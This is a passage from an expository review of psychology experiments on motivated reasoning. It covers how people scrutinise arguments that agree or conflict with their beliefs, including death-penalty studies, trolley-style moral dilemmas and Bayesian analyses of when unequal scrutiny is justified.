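In all these experiments, people on both sides saw the same material, so a difference in quality can't explain why supporters and opponents disagreed about which side had the stronger case. Edwards and Smith needed this safeguard because some of their pairs of arguments were unevenly matched. On executing murderers under 16, the argument against averaged 3.9 and the argument in favour 2.9, although the two sides' averages across all seven issues were almost equal.

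Ratings can also differ because the two sides disagree about a premise. An argument against gun control might say that guns in the home prevent burglaries. People who have read good evidence for this claim should rate the argument as stronger than people who have read good evidence against it, even if both groups apply the same standard. Their ratings would then differ just as the prior belief effect predicts. Taber and Lodge edited their arguments to similar length, but the arguments still differed in content, which is why Ditto and colleagues left them out of their review.

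Moral arguments can have the same problem even when nobody disputes the facts. Nearly everyone accepts the premises of Edwards and Smith's two arguments about the death penalty, that courts sometimes convict innocent people and that an executed murderer can't kill again. But someone who cares more about avoiding the execution of innocent people than about preventing further murders may think that "abolish the death penalty" follows quite well from the first premise and that "keep it" doesn't follow from the second. Those values could explain both the ratings and the person's opposition to the death penalty, even if the person looked equally hard for faults in both arguments.

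A researcher could find out which explanation is right by checking whether people give a reason the same weight on other issues. Suppose a death-penalty supporter gives little weight to the risk of punishing innocent people. If he also gives it little weight when it counts against a law he dislikes, he is at least consistent, but if he then finds it compelling, his values don't explain his first rating. Edwards and Smith didn't test this.

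Lord and colleagues' design is less open to the objection because their imaginary studies used the same method but reported opposite results. A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty may disagree about whether comparing states is a good way to study murder, but that disagreement doesn't explain why each thinks better of the method when it gives the answer they expect. The drawback of such close matching was that they asked about a factual question, whether the death penalty deters murder, rather than whether it is wrong. Reversing the results of an imaginary study is easier than reversing a moral reason while keeping it equally plausible.

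### Whether balanced arguments drive people further apart

In Lord and colleagues' experiment, supporters of the death penalty said they had become more supportive after reading both studies, and opponents said they had become more opposed. Lord and colleagues concluded that the same mixed evidence had pushed people who already disagreed further apart, an effect called *attitude polarization*. If it were common, giving people balanced information could make political disagreements worse.

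Lord and colleagues' result depended on asking people how much their views had changed, which people may not judge accurately. *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon* (Miller, McHoskey and colleagues, 1993) found substantial bias in how people assessed essays on two controversial issues, and polarization in their reports of how their views on capital punishment had changed. But Guess and Coppock note that none of the replications that compared attitudes before and after the experiment found polarization.

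Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that genuine polarization after mixed evidence happens, but not often. They count a move from a moderate position to an extreme one as genuine polarization, but not a move from neutral to a moderate view, which they argue may just mean that someone has worked out what they think. Their finding needn't conflict with the replications, since a few people can become more extreme without shifting a group's average.

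Taber and Lodge suspected that the failed replications had used material too bland to arouse partisan feelings. In their own studies, attitudes did become stronger after people read the campaign arguments, especially among students with the strongest initial views and the most political knowledge. Taber, Cann and Kucsova also reported polarization.

Guess and Coppock mainly object that Lord and colleagues had no control group. Every participant read one study on each side, so they could not be compared with people who had read nothing or had read two studies on the same side. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (circulated in 2018, published in 2020) reports three experiments that randomly varied the information people received. The first surveyed 2,122 Americans about gun control shortly after a mass shooting in Orlando, when feelings were presumably strong. The others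 concerned the minimum wage and the death penalty. None of them found *backlash*, in which a group moves away from the position that the information supports.

The death-penalty experiment, which had 686 participants, shows why this doesn't contradict the prior belief effect. The corrected results in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* show that, among supporters of the death penalty, each study against deterrence lowered support by about a third of a point on a 7-point scale. Yet supporters who read one study on each side rated the study against deterrence as much less well done and less convincing. People can apparently judge evidence harshly and still move towards its conclusion. The experiment is less informative about opponents of the death penalty, whose views did not change significantly in either direction.

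Someone who looked only at people's final opinions could miss asymmetric scrutiny. Two people might both shift their opinions after reading an unwelcome argument, even though one judged it fairly and the other shifted less than a fair reading would have required.

Guess and Coppock acknowledge that their averages can't rule out backlash in a few individuals. The issues they tested were prominent, but not necessarily the ones each participant cared about most. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, addressed this by asking people which issues mattered most to them and having the language model GPT-3 write arguments about those issues. They also encouraged people to reason in a partisan way, which should have made polarization more likely.

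The first two of their five experiments followed Taber and Lodge in mixing arguments from both sides. People's attitudes did not become stronger, and in the second experiment people became somewhat less certain. In the third, people read a longer, first-person argument against their own position and became slightly more moderate.

People's attitudes polarized only when the model's arguments were openly hostile to their positions. In the fourth experiment, people who read such arguments became more extreme in their attitudes and defended their positions more strongly. The fifth included both a milder and a hostile counterargument, and only the hostile one made attitudes more extreme. An argument's tone can therefore change how people respond to it even on an issue they already care deeply about, so paired arguments need to match in tone as well as in length and logic.

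## Experiments on moral principles and moral reasons

It is hard to reverse a moral reason without making it more or less plausible. Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, avoided this problem by asking people whether it is right to kill an innocent person to save others. They kept the reason the same and varied the victim's race or nationality. No fact settles that question, but someone who answers it on principle should give the same answer whoever the victim is.

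The question involves two conflicting kinds of principle. On a *consequentialist* principle, killing one person can be right if it saves enough others. On a *deontological* principle, some acts are wrong even when they would lead to better results. Philosophers disagree about which is correct, but the experiments don't depend on the answer.

### One principle and two victims

Uhlmann and colleagues first asked 238 students at the University of California, Irvine, which facts about a victim should affect whether it is acceptable to harm that person for a greater good. Most students said that race (87%) and nationality (87%) should not matter, but only 38% said the same about age. Liberals and conservatives gave similar answers. So if people judge the killing of a Black man and a white man differently, most of them are breaking a rule they accept.

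Three of the experiments then gave each person one version of a story:

- **Footbridge.** A man throws a large stranger in front of a runaway trolley to save 100 people trapped in a bus. In one version he kills "Tyrone Payton" to save members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other he kills "Chip Ellsworth III" to save members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers chose the names to suggest a Black victim and a white one without mentioning race.
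- **Lifeboat.** Someone must decide whether to throw a dying man off an overcrowded lifeboat before it sinks. Only the man's name changes, so the race of the people saved can't explain the result.
- **Military attack.** Commanders in Iraq order an attack that they know may kill civilians, though they don't intend it to. Either American forces kill Iraqi civilians or Iraqi insurgents kill American civilians.

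People rated the act or decision, as well as general statements such as that a few innocent people must sometimes be left to die for a greater good. Uhlmann and colleagues combined the answers into a single score for consequentialism.

| Story | People | Effect of version among liberals | Effect of version among conservatives | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 88 | −0.40 (p = .002) | 0.01 (p = .93) | 0.20 (p = .03) |
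| Lifeboat | 176 | −0.19 (p = .02) | 0.05 (p = .54) | 0.12 (p = .03) |
| Military attack | 144 | 0.16 (p = .24) | −0.35 (p = .01) | −0.26 (p < .01) |

The first two columns of effects are regression estimates for people one standard deviation to the left or right of the sample's average. A negative number means that they accepted the killing less when the victim was Tyrone rather than Chip, or American rather than Iraqi. The gap between the two versions is twice the number shown. The last column gives the interaction between version and politics. (For the military story the paper prints −2.6, but the standard error and t-value imply −0.26.)

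Liberals were less willing to sacrifice Tyrone than Chip, and conservatives were more willing to accept Iraqi deaths than American ones. Each group was inconsistent on a different issue, so it is hard to attribute the results to one side reasoning worse in general. People also seemed unaware of the effect. When the researchers asked the 80 members of the public in the lifeboat experiment whether they would have answered differently about a victim of another race, 92% said no.

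The differences between liberals and conservatives in the footbridge and lifeboat experiments only just reached statistical significance. The combined score also mixes people's verdict on the killing with their view of the general principle, so a change in the score doesn't prove that their view of the principle changed. And the military story changes who attacks as well as who dies. A conservative who thought that only the Americans were fighting for a just cause would have a reason to excuse only the American attack, whatever the nationality of the victims.

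These experiments relied on people's existing politics, but Uhlmann and colleagues also tried to create a preference. They had 92 students unscramble sentences containing either patriotic words, such as "flag" and "loyal", or words such as "diversity" and "equal", and then read the military story. Students who saw the patriotic words were more accepting of the killing of Iraqi civilians (4.17 against 3.59 on a 7-point scale), while the two groups did not differ reliably about American civilians (3.60 against 3.93). Random assignment makes this a better test of cause and effect, but the key result was borderline (p = .05), and other experiments that used word puzzles to influence attitudes have often failed to replicate.

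### How showing both versions can hide the bias

Liberals might defend their answers by arguing, for example, that a Black man's life should count for more because of past injustice. To test this, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 38 students both versions of the footbridge story, on separate pages and in varying order, and told them not to turn back. Students who believed that race mattered could have answered differently the second time.

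Hardly any did. The correlation between the two scores was 0.98, and 24 of the 38 students had identical scores. When the researchers asked whether race should be a consideration, every student said it shouldn't.

But the liberals' answers still depended on which victim they had read about first. Their average scores, in standard deviations from the mean of the whole sample, were:

| | Score for Tyrone | Score for Chip |
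|---|---|---|
| Liberals who read about Tyrone first | −0.45 | −0.51 |
| Liberals who read about Chip first | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Liberals' first answers differed by 0.64 standard deviations depending on the victim, from −0.45 for Tyrone to 0.19 for Chip. Apparently, the victim's race influenced their first judgment, and they then repeated that answer to be consistent. Each group's two scores were almost the same, so a researcher who compared only those might conclude that liberals treat the victims alike.

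The same thing could happen with a matched pair of arguments. The test relies on the difference *a* − *b*, where *a* and *b* are a judge's errors in rating the first and second arguments. If the judge notices the match and copies the first rating, *b* equals *a* and the difference is zero, however large the original error was.

With only 38 students, the evidence that order mattered is weak. The published test, F(1, 68) = 4.82, p = .032, has more degrees of freedom than 38 people should provide. The analysis seems to have counted each student's two nearly identical answers as separate observations, which would make the result look stronger than it is. The students' consistency is much clearer, and it alone makes within-person comparisons risky.

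One remedy is to show each half of a pair to a different, randomly chosen group. This reveals a bias in the group but not which individuals have it. A language model doesn't have this limit because it can judge each half in a fresh conversation.

People sometimes show the bias even when they see both sides. Edwards and Smith's students rated arguments on both sides of every issue and still favoured their own side. The paired arguments gave different reasons, though, so a student could rate one above the other without any obvious inconsistency. By contrast, the stories about Chip and Tyrone were so alike that anyone could see they should be judged the same way. Close matching makes unequal ratings stronger evidence of bias, but it also makes the purpose of the test easier to guess.

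### Rationalization and why moral questions invite it

Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, describe what may be happening when people choose principles to fit a verdict. In *rationalization*, as they define it, a person favours a conclusion because of something that is not a good reason to believe it. The same influence then distorts the person's search for a justification, and the resulting justification omits it.

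In one example, Dana buys a newspaper and gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She tells herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that he has sold her wet papers before, and that almost everyone would keep the money. If she had seen someone else get the extra money, she would have thought it plainly wrong for them to keep it.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two questions to diagnose such cases. Would Dana have stayed as confident without these justifications? Would she have found them good enough if she had not wanted the money? A "yes" to the first or a "no" to the second suggests rationalization, though neither proves it. Someone desperate for a justification may fail to find one and give up, and someone who rationalizes may find an excellent argument by chance.

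An observer can't rerun Dana's morning without her wish for the money. Uhlmann and colleagues did something close to this for groups by assigning the victims' names at random, which changed what liberals wanted to conclude but not the moral principle.

Moral questions seem especially open to this sort of influence. *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, by Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, builds on Ditto, Pizarro and Tannenbaum's work on motivated moral reasoning. Liu and colleagues point out that a moral judgment is always an evaluation of something as good or bad, and that people care intensely about such evaluations. They cite an experiment by Mark Alicke in which people read about a young man who had a car accident while hurrying home. People thought he had done more to cause the accident if he was hurrying to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide their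 anniversary present.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis add that moral arguments can rarely be checked against an outside answer and depend on many small judgments, such as whether two cases are really alike or whether an objection is serious. Slight biases in these judgments can together change the verdict, even if no single judgment looks unreasonable.

Training in philosophy doesn't seem to prevent this. In experiments by Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their verdicts as much as it affected other people's. Afterwards, the philosophers were also at least as likely as other people to endorse general principles that fitted their verdicts. But Schwitzgebel and Ellis don't think all moral reasoning is like this. They mention people whom the philosopher Peter Singer has persuaded to give most of their wealth to charity, and few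 of them can have wanted to be convinced.

### Reasons for a choice already made

In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) tested how often reasons change people's minds about moral questions. Participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma, then saw reasons for their choice, reasons for the other option, or both, and chose again.

People who saw only opposing reasons changed their choice more often than those who saw only supporting ones, but the difference was small. Most people kept their original choice whichever reasons they saw, and that choice predicted the final one far better than the reasons did. People also rated reasons for their choice more favourably than reasons against it, regardless of how they said they had made the choice.

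*Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization* (Stanley, Henne and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up with 3,001 people, used almost the same procedure for five policy questions: fracking, animal testing, drone strikes, the gold standard and standardized school tests. The researchers chose these partly because people were less likely to have rehearsed arguments about them than about gun control or the death penalty. People rated eight reasons for one side, eight for the other, or all sixteen, on a scale from 1 to 9.

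Of the 1,000 people who saw both sides, only 85 changed their position. Among the other 915, the difference between ratings of the two sides shifted by 3.58 points depending on which side people had chosen, so people favoured their own side's reasons by an average of about 1.8 points. The gap was nearly the same, at 1.78 points, between people who saw only reasons for their own position and people who saw only reasons against theirs, again leaving out those who changed their minds. Seeing both sides did not reduce the bias here, presumably because the sixteen reasons were too different for people to notice that they were applying unequal standards.

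People might have favoured one set of reasons because those reasons had already convinced them. To address this, Stanley and colleagues adjusted for how much people said they knew about the issue and how many of the reasons were new to them. The 3.58-point shift fell only to 3.12. The 234 people who said they had chosen on an immediate feeling, without considering any reasons, still favoured their own side's reasons by about 1.4 points on average.

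This makes earlier deliberation a less likely explanation for the result. But people's values could still explain both the immediate feeling and the later ratings, as they could in Edwards and Smith's experiments. Uhlmann and colleagues' design is less open to this objection because it keeps the principle the same and changes only the case.

Even when people change a moral judgment, reasons may play little part. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), people judged the same dilemmas on several occasions. Those who changed their answers between the first two occasions were more likely than others to change them again on the next, and few of the changes came from people who said they had thought more about a dilemma or discussed it. So when people seem to treat two arguments inconsistently, some of the difference may be ordinary instability, which researchers can estimate by asking about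 the same argument twice.

### Moral views that change factual beliefs

People can also protect a moral verdict by changing what they believe about the facts. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, asked more than 1,500 people about the death penalty, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and teaching high school students about condoms. Participants first said how right or wrong each practice was regardless of its consequences, then estimated its benefits and drawbacks.

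Few people held mixed views, such as that the death penalty is wrong but deters murder. The more immoral people found a practice in itself, the more harm and the less good they expected from it. Similarly, in the footbridge dilemma, people who thought it wrong to push the man also thought that his body was less likely to stop the trolley and that his death would be more painful.

The pattern could mean only that people condemn practices they believe to be harmful. Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment in which people read an essay arguing that the death penalty was either right or wrong in itself. Neither essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other consequence. The essays changed both people's moral views and their factual beliefs. People who read that the death penalty was inherently wrong came to think it was less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent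 people, while those who read the opposite essay shifted the other way.

A moral essay gave readers no new information about deterrence, so their estimates should not have moved much if they had been weighing the evidence evenly all along. It may have reminded them of factual arguments they already knew, though, and they may have changed their estimates in response.

In the original surveys, the link between moral and factual beliefs was stronger among conservatives. According to a commentary on the research website Cultural Cognition, the link was also significant among liberals, the difference was modest, and other research mostly finds similar amounts of motivated reasoning on both sides.

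These results complicate the defence that people may rate an argument as weak because they honestly doubt its premise. If an opponent of the death penalty doubts that it deters murder because he finds executions wrong, his moral view has still influenced his scrutiny, through his belief about the premise. Asking him about the premise just before he reads the argument won't reveal this, since his moral view may already have shaped his answer.

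### An unequal standard as a considered policy

Some people may apply unequal standards deliberately. In *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020) tested whether people think a morally good belief needs less evidence.

In one story, Adam learns that campus police have found cocaine in the room of his old friend John. John says it isn't his and asks Adam to trust him, but John has no roommate and people have seen him with drug dealers. Participants estimated the probability that John was innocent as a perfectly detached computer would calculate it from all of Adam's information, and then said what probability Adam ought to believe. Their average answers were 39% for the computer and 44% for Adam.

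Across six such stories, 839 participants recommended, on average, a belief of 31% for the computer and 41% for the person with a moral reason to be optimistic. They also thought the evidence allowed the person slightly more optimism than the computer, up to 54% rather than 50%, but no more pessimism, so they weren't simply allowing people to be less precise than machines. About one participant in six recommended a belief more optimistic than they themselves thought the evidence could support.

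In a second experiment with 1,021 people, Adam shared everything he knew with Jasmine, who was no longer close to John but preferred not to think that anyone would get involved with drugs. When Adam and Jasmine both decided that John was innocent, participants judged Adam's belief to be better supported, although both had the same evidence. Across four such stories, the average rating was 3.87 out of 7 for the character in Adam's position and 3.37 for the one in Jasmine's.

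An unequal standard can reasonably be called a policy if a person can state it and would stand by it after seeing both cases together. The standard that Cusimano and Lombrozo found meets this test, since participants judged Adam alongside the computer or Jasmine and still treated them differently. The liberals who read about both Chip and Tyrone rejected race as a consideration and treated the two men the same, so whatever influenced their first answers was not a policy they were willing to defend. Showing people both cases together can therefore be useful as a follow-up, to test whether they endorse a difference already found between separate groups.

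Endorsing a standard doesn't make it a good one, but being open about it matters. If Adam says he believes John out of loyalty, he is not rationalizing in Schwitzgebel and Ellis's sense, because he has named what influenced him. He is rationalizing if loyalty leads him to decide that the police evidence is weak and he mentions only the evidence.

Cusimano and Lombrozo's participants wanted more evidence for beliefs that could wrong somebody. Such a policy also wouldn't justify a meat-eater who questions a survey only when it goes against him. If eating meat is wrong, the belief that it is acceptable is the harmful one, so under this policy he should look harder at the survey that supports him.

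## When unequal scrutiny is justified

A historian who reads a clever defence of slavery will probably assume it contains a mistake and start looking for it. Few people would call her biased. She has excellent grounds for thinking that slavery was wrong, and an argument for a false conclusion usually contains a mistake. The main objection to treating asymmetric scrutiny as a sign of motivated reasoning is that, as in her case, someone with good grounds for a verdict should expect arguments against it to contain more mistakes than arguments for it. The objection is partly right, and some simple probability theory shows how much of it is right.

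### How many flaws to expect

Bayes' rule describes how new evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Someone who is 90% sure of a claim gives it odds of 9 to 1. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The judge's prior is the odds they give the claim before seeing the evidence. The *likelihood ratio* measures the weight of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way, so it should not change the odds.

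Suppose that 40% of arguments for true conclusions contain a flaw, compared with 90% of arguments for false ones. A judge who is 90% sure of a verdict should expect a flaw in an argument for it with probability

0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45,

and in an argument against it with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85.

A judge who thinks the verdict is as likely to be false as true should expect flaws in 65% of the arguments on both sides. If *p* is the judge's confidence in the verdict, the expected gap between the two sides is (2*p* − 1) times the difference between the flaw rates of arguments for false and true conclusions. The gap is zero if the judge is undecided or if people defend true conclusions as badly as false ones. Someone who thinks most popular arguments about a question are poor therefore has little reason to expect the other side's to be much worse.

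The same numbers can justify spending more effort on one side. If the judge starts at 90% and checks a single argument so thoroughly that she would find any flaw, her confidence should change as follows:

| Result of the check | Confidence in the verdict afterwards |
|---|---|
| No flaw in an argument for it | 98% |
| A flaw in an argument for it | 80% |
| A flaw in an argument against it | 95% |
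| No flaw in an argument against it | 60% |

Checking the opposing argument could lower her confidence by 30 points, while checking the supporting one can't change it by more than 10. She will usually find a flaw in the opposing argument, which raises her confidence by only about 5 points. But if she has time to check only one properly, it makes sense to pick the one that could change her mind most.

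But she must then accept the result. An argument for a true conclusion is six times as likely to be flawless as an argument for a false one (60% versus 10%), so finding an argument flawless should multiply the odds of its conclusion by six, whichever side it is on. Her prior affects how often she expects to find a flawless opposing argument, but doesn't weaken the argument when she finds one.

### Counting the prior only once

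People can rarely check an argument or a study thoroughly. They often have to guess whether it has faults they can't see, and what they already believe can reasonably affect that guess.

In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993), Jonathan Koehler found that scientists judged research reports to be of higher quality when the reports agreed with their beliefs. The effect was larger for general judgments, such as overall methodological quality, than for specific ones, such as whether the researchers had randomized properly. He also gave a Bayesian analysis on which this pattern might be defensible. Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, cites Koehler for the point that even perfectly rational people will use their prior beliefs to judge a source when they are unsure how reliable it is. For example, scientists should be more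 sceptical of a study that contradicts a well-established finding.

Suppose half the studies of a question are reliable and always get the right answer, while the other half are unreliable and do no better than a coin toss. A judge can't tell which are which, and she is 90% sure of the answer. If a study agrees with her, she should think it 64% likely to be reliable. If a study disagrees with her, she should think it only 17% likely to be reliable, because she should expect unreliable studies to disagree with her half the time and reliable ones only a tenth of the time. So it can be right to rate two studies very differently even when their visible methods are the same.

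The study that disagrees with her should still lower her confidence. She had a 75% chance of seeing such a result if she is wrong and a 25% chance if she is right, so the likelihood ratio is 3 against her and her confidence should fall from 90% to 75%. If she first lowered the study's reliability to 17% and then used that figure to decide how far to move, she would make the mistake of counting her prior twice, and her confidence would fall only to about 87%.

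This mistake does more damage as evidence accumulates. Two independent studies that disagree with her should lower her confidence to 50%, but double counting would leave it at 81%. One study on each side should leave her confidence at 90%, where it started, but double counting would raise it to about 97% even though the evidence was balanced.

Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, uses the likelihood ratio to define what goes wrong in such cases. People should set this ratio, the weight they give to evidence, by criteria that help them find the truth. In confirmation bias, Kahan argues, it depends instead on what the person already believes. In politically motivated reasoning, it depends on whether the evidence supports the position of a group that matters to the person's identity. The judge who double-counts shows confirmation bias, but she may not want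 either answer to be true. Someone can therefore give an argument clearly too little weight without having a motive to reject it.

A prior also gives no reason to judge a fault differently when it is visible in both arguments. The meat-eater who reads about surveys in two towns may know from experience that most people accept eating meat, and so reasonably suspect that the survey with the surprising result was badly done. But majorities are sometimes wrong about morals, and he can't reasonably raise that objection only when the majority disagrees with him. Both arguments have this weakness, and his confidence about meat doesn't affect how serious it is.

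### Allowing for a one-sided search

The philosopher Thomas Kelly gave a different defence of unequal scrutiny in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). Scientists work harder to explain results that don't fit an accepted theory than results that do, and people generally consider this reasonable. People who look harder at counterevidence also tend to find other explanations for it. Once someone has found a good alternative explanation, the evidence gives weaker support to the original conclusion, and it would be odd to ignore the explanation because of what prompted the search.

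This defends how the judge treats the faults she found, but it doesn't cover the faults she missed on the side she barely examined. Suppose she thoroughly checks arguments against her verdict but only glances at arguments for it, catching just three in ten of their flaws. Then 88% of the arguments for the verdict will pass if it is true, and 73% will pass if it is false. When one passes, she should therefore multiply the odds of the verdict by 0.88/0.73, or about 1.2. If she treats finding nothing wrong as equally strong evidence on both sides, she will multiply them by six.

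Reading more arguments won't correct this error. If the verdict is false and she reads equal numbers of arguments for and against it, her odds that it is true will typically grow by a factor of about 1.4 with each pair. She could become nearly certain of the false verdict even if she judged every flaw she found fairly.

The correction applies only to arguments in which she found no flaw. A flaw she finds is equally strong evidence however hard she searched, because a more thorough search increases the chance of catching a flaw by the same proportion whether the argument's conclusion is true or false. She can either search both sides equally hard or treat finding no flaw in a quick search as weak evidence.

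### Why many experiments cannot separate preference from prior

People may judge one side more harshly because of a preference or a strong prior, and researchers need to find out which is responsible. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that most research on climate change beliefs can't distinguish the two. In their model, a belief consists of a best guess and a degree of uncertainty about it. New information moves the guess by an amount that depends on how far the information is from the guess, how sure the person was and how credible they find the information.

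Motivated reasoning can be hard to distinguish from distrust of a source. One climate sceptic might dismiss a scientific report because he wants to remain a sceptic, while another might want the truth but distrust climate scientists. Both give the report little weight and end up with the same belief. Druckman and McGrath call this the *observational equivalence problem*. In one experiment they discuss, a message about the scientific consensus increased belief in human-caused climate change among Democrats and among Republicans who knew little about the subject, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. Motivated reasoning could explain this result, but so could knowledgeable Republicans' distrust of climate scientists. The difference matters in practice because a sceptic who distrusts climate scientists might listen to a source he trusted.

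However, trust depends partly on agreement. In *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, people judged experts who had expressed a view on abortion. Agreement with the expert affected their judgments more than twice as much as the expert's having a relevant academic background. This need not be motivated reasoning, since someone who is confident in their view on abortion may reasonably think that people who get it wrong have poor judgment.

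The same dispute surrounds the largest review of political experiments. Ditto and colleagues combined 51 matched-information experiments involving more than 18,000 participants. The correlation between whether information suited people's politics and how favourably they rated it averaged 0.245, with no significant difference between liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255). The effect is modest, explaining about 6% of the variation in ratings, but it appeared across many topics and methods.

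The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied that the experiments covered an unrepresentative set of issues and didn't demonstrate bias, because it is rational to evaluate new information in the light of what one already believes. The reviewers answered in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* (Ditto et al., 2019) that Bayes' rule lets prior beliefs affect the final conclusion but doesn't determine the likelihood ratio. If people judged evidence purely by whether it fitted their beliefs, no evidence could correct them. This is another reason the review counted only ratings of the information itself.

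The reply is right about the weight of evidence, but ratings of quality don't measure weight directly. The judge who thought a study 17% likely to be reliable was rating it correctly. She would be double counting only if she then gave the study too little weight. The defence of the review therefore works better for specific judgments than for general impressions of quality. In one experiment the review cites, people were more likely to accept the same mark on a ballot as a legitimate vote if it was for their own candidate. A belief that one's candidate is popular or virtuous can hardly justify that difference. By contrast, Ditto et al. concede that someone judging an unfamiliar policy can sensibly rely on the endorsement of a party they trust.

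They also described results like these to 401 Americans, and more than 90% considered each one evidence of bias. The figure was 98% for the finding that people rated a study's methods more favourably when it supported their politics. This shows that most people reject the unequal standard when they see it described. It doesn't show whether probability theory permits that standard, which most of them have probably never had reason to work out.

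Williams points out that people also misjudge arguments when they have no stake in the conclusion. They are more likely to call an argument valid if it concludes that roses are living things than if it concludes that mice are insects, even when the logic is the same. Validity doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is true, so this is an error, but not a motivated one.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich suggests that the priors people bring to political experiments are products of motivated reasoning. Williams replies that this may be true, but the experiments can't show it because they don't test where the priors came from. He thinks researchers could make progress by choosing topics on which people have no prior beliefs, by measuring people's priors and removing their influence, or by changing people's goals directly. He also warns that an imaginative enough critic can explain almost any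 result without appealing to motives, so researchers should ask which explanation is more plausible overall.

Researchers can at least measure beliefs separately. In the two studies in *Reasoning about climate change*, people's party correlated with their prior beliefs about climate change at only 0.34 and 0.44, and most Republicans believed that humans were causing it. Using party membership as a stand-in for belief would therefore misclassify many people. *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science* similarly criticizes earlier research on unwelcome scientific claims for not controlling for how credible people found the claims beforehand.

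Kahan's preferred test keeps the evidence the same and changes which group it seems to favour. In one experiment, people took a short reasoning test and then judged whether it was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded someone is. Some were told that people who accept climate change score higher on it, and others that sceptics do. People rated the test as better evidence when told that their own side scored higher, and the effect was strongest among those who scored highest themselves. Few people probably had a settled opinion about the test beforehand, but many presumably believed that their own side was more open-minded, which would be a reason to doubt a test that ranked it lower. The design therefore weakens the Bayesian explanation but doesn't rule it out.

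Kahan describes an experiment by Khanna and Sood in which people interpreted data about gun control. Paying for correct answers reduced political slant among people who were good with numbers. If they had already been giving their honest best judgment, payment should have made little difference, although it might have made them work more carefully. Kahan thinks payment may change people's task from expressing who they are to finding out what is true.

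### Blinded ratings as a benchmark

In four experiments with 4,010 people, Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, recorded participants' views on a topic, then randomly assigned them to rate a study's methods either before or after learning its result. Ratings made before learning the result, called *blinded ratings*, can't depend on whether the result is welcome. If participants' views affected only the ratings made afterward, different preferences about research methods could not explain the effect.

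In the first experiment described in Celniker's *Blinding Evaluations of Scientific Evidence Reveals and Reduces Partisan Biases* (2022), 501 people read about a study that compared murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states, where only one state in each pair had the death penalty. They answered questions such as whether ten pairs were enough and how well the murder rate measures violent crime. In that study, murder rates were lower in the death-penalty state in eight of the ten pairs.

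A later experiment repeated this with 1,007 people. The average ratings of the study's quality, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| Prior belief that the death penalty deters crime | Rated before seeing the result | Rated after seeing the result |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than average | 5.22 | 4.11 |
| Average | 5.20 | 4.71 |
| Stronger than average | 5.19 | 5.32 |

(Weaker and stronger mean one standard deviation below and above the average.)

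Before they knew the result, people who doubted that the death penalty deters crime rated the study as highly as people who believed it does. Afterwards, the two groups' ratings differed by more than a point. The blinded ratings also show whether a judge was too harsh on one side or too lenient on the other, which a matched pair can't. Here nearly all the difference came from the doubters' harshness. They rated the study 1.11 points lower once they knew the result, while believers rated it only 0.13 points higher, which was not a significant change.

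To separate preferences from priors, the researchers measured both how much people supported the death penalty and how strongly they believed it deters crime. The two were closely correlated (0.76). In the larger death-penalty experiment, each predicted the unblinded ratings even after accounting for the other, and neither predicted the blinded ones. But most of their influence was shared, and the smaller experiments gave less consistent results. Only belief in deterrence had a clear effect of its own in the first death-penalty experiment, while only support for trigger warnings did in a 500-person experiment about whether the warnings reduce anxiety.

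In the last experiment, 2,002 people read a description of Ditto and colleagues' own review of political bias, with made-up results. Some read that liberals were about twice as biased as conservatives, and others read the reverse. People's feelings about the two parties and their beliefs about which side was more biased both affected the unblinded ratings. The effect was similar for liberals and conservatives, and stronger among people who were more confident in their beliefs or identified more strongly with a party.

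Celniker concludes that these results refute the idea that people evaluate political evidence purely to find the truth. He acknowledges the argument that a confident person may rationally downgrade a study that contradicts them, but says it fails if there is any doubt about the truth. That is too strong, because the judge in the earlier example was only 90% sure and was still right to think a contradicting study less reliable. People who had seen the result knew something that the blinded group didn't, and it could have been evidence of faults they couldn't see.

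His other argument is better. The result may suggest hidden faults, but it doesn't show whether ten pairs of states are enough. His measure of quality mixed specific questions like this one with more general ones, such as how valid people would find the results, so the averages alone don't show that the specific answers changed. But people's answers to all the questions were closely related, so the general ones probably don't account for the whole effect. Comparing the two groups question by question would be more decisive.

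The separate effect of preferences is also less conclusive than it looks. One question with seven possible answers can't measure exactly how strongly someone believes in deterrence. Since supporters of the death penalty mostly believe that it deters crime, their support may reflect some of the belief that the question missed. Some of the apparent effect of preference could therefore come from a poorly measured prior belief. The experiments are still better evidence of motivated reasoning than studies that measured neither preferences nor prior beliefs, and they make it hard to argue that the two sides merely disagree about what good research looks like.

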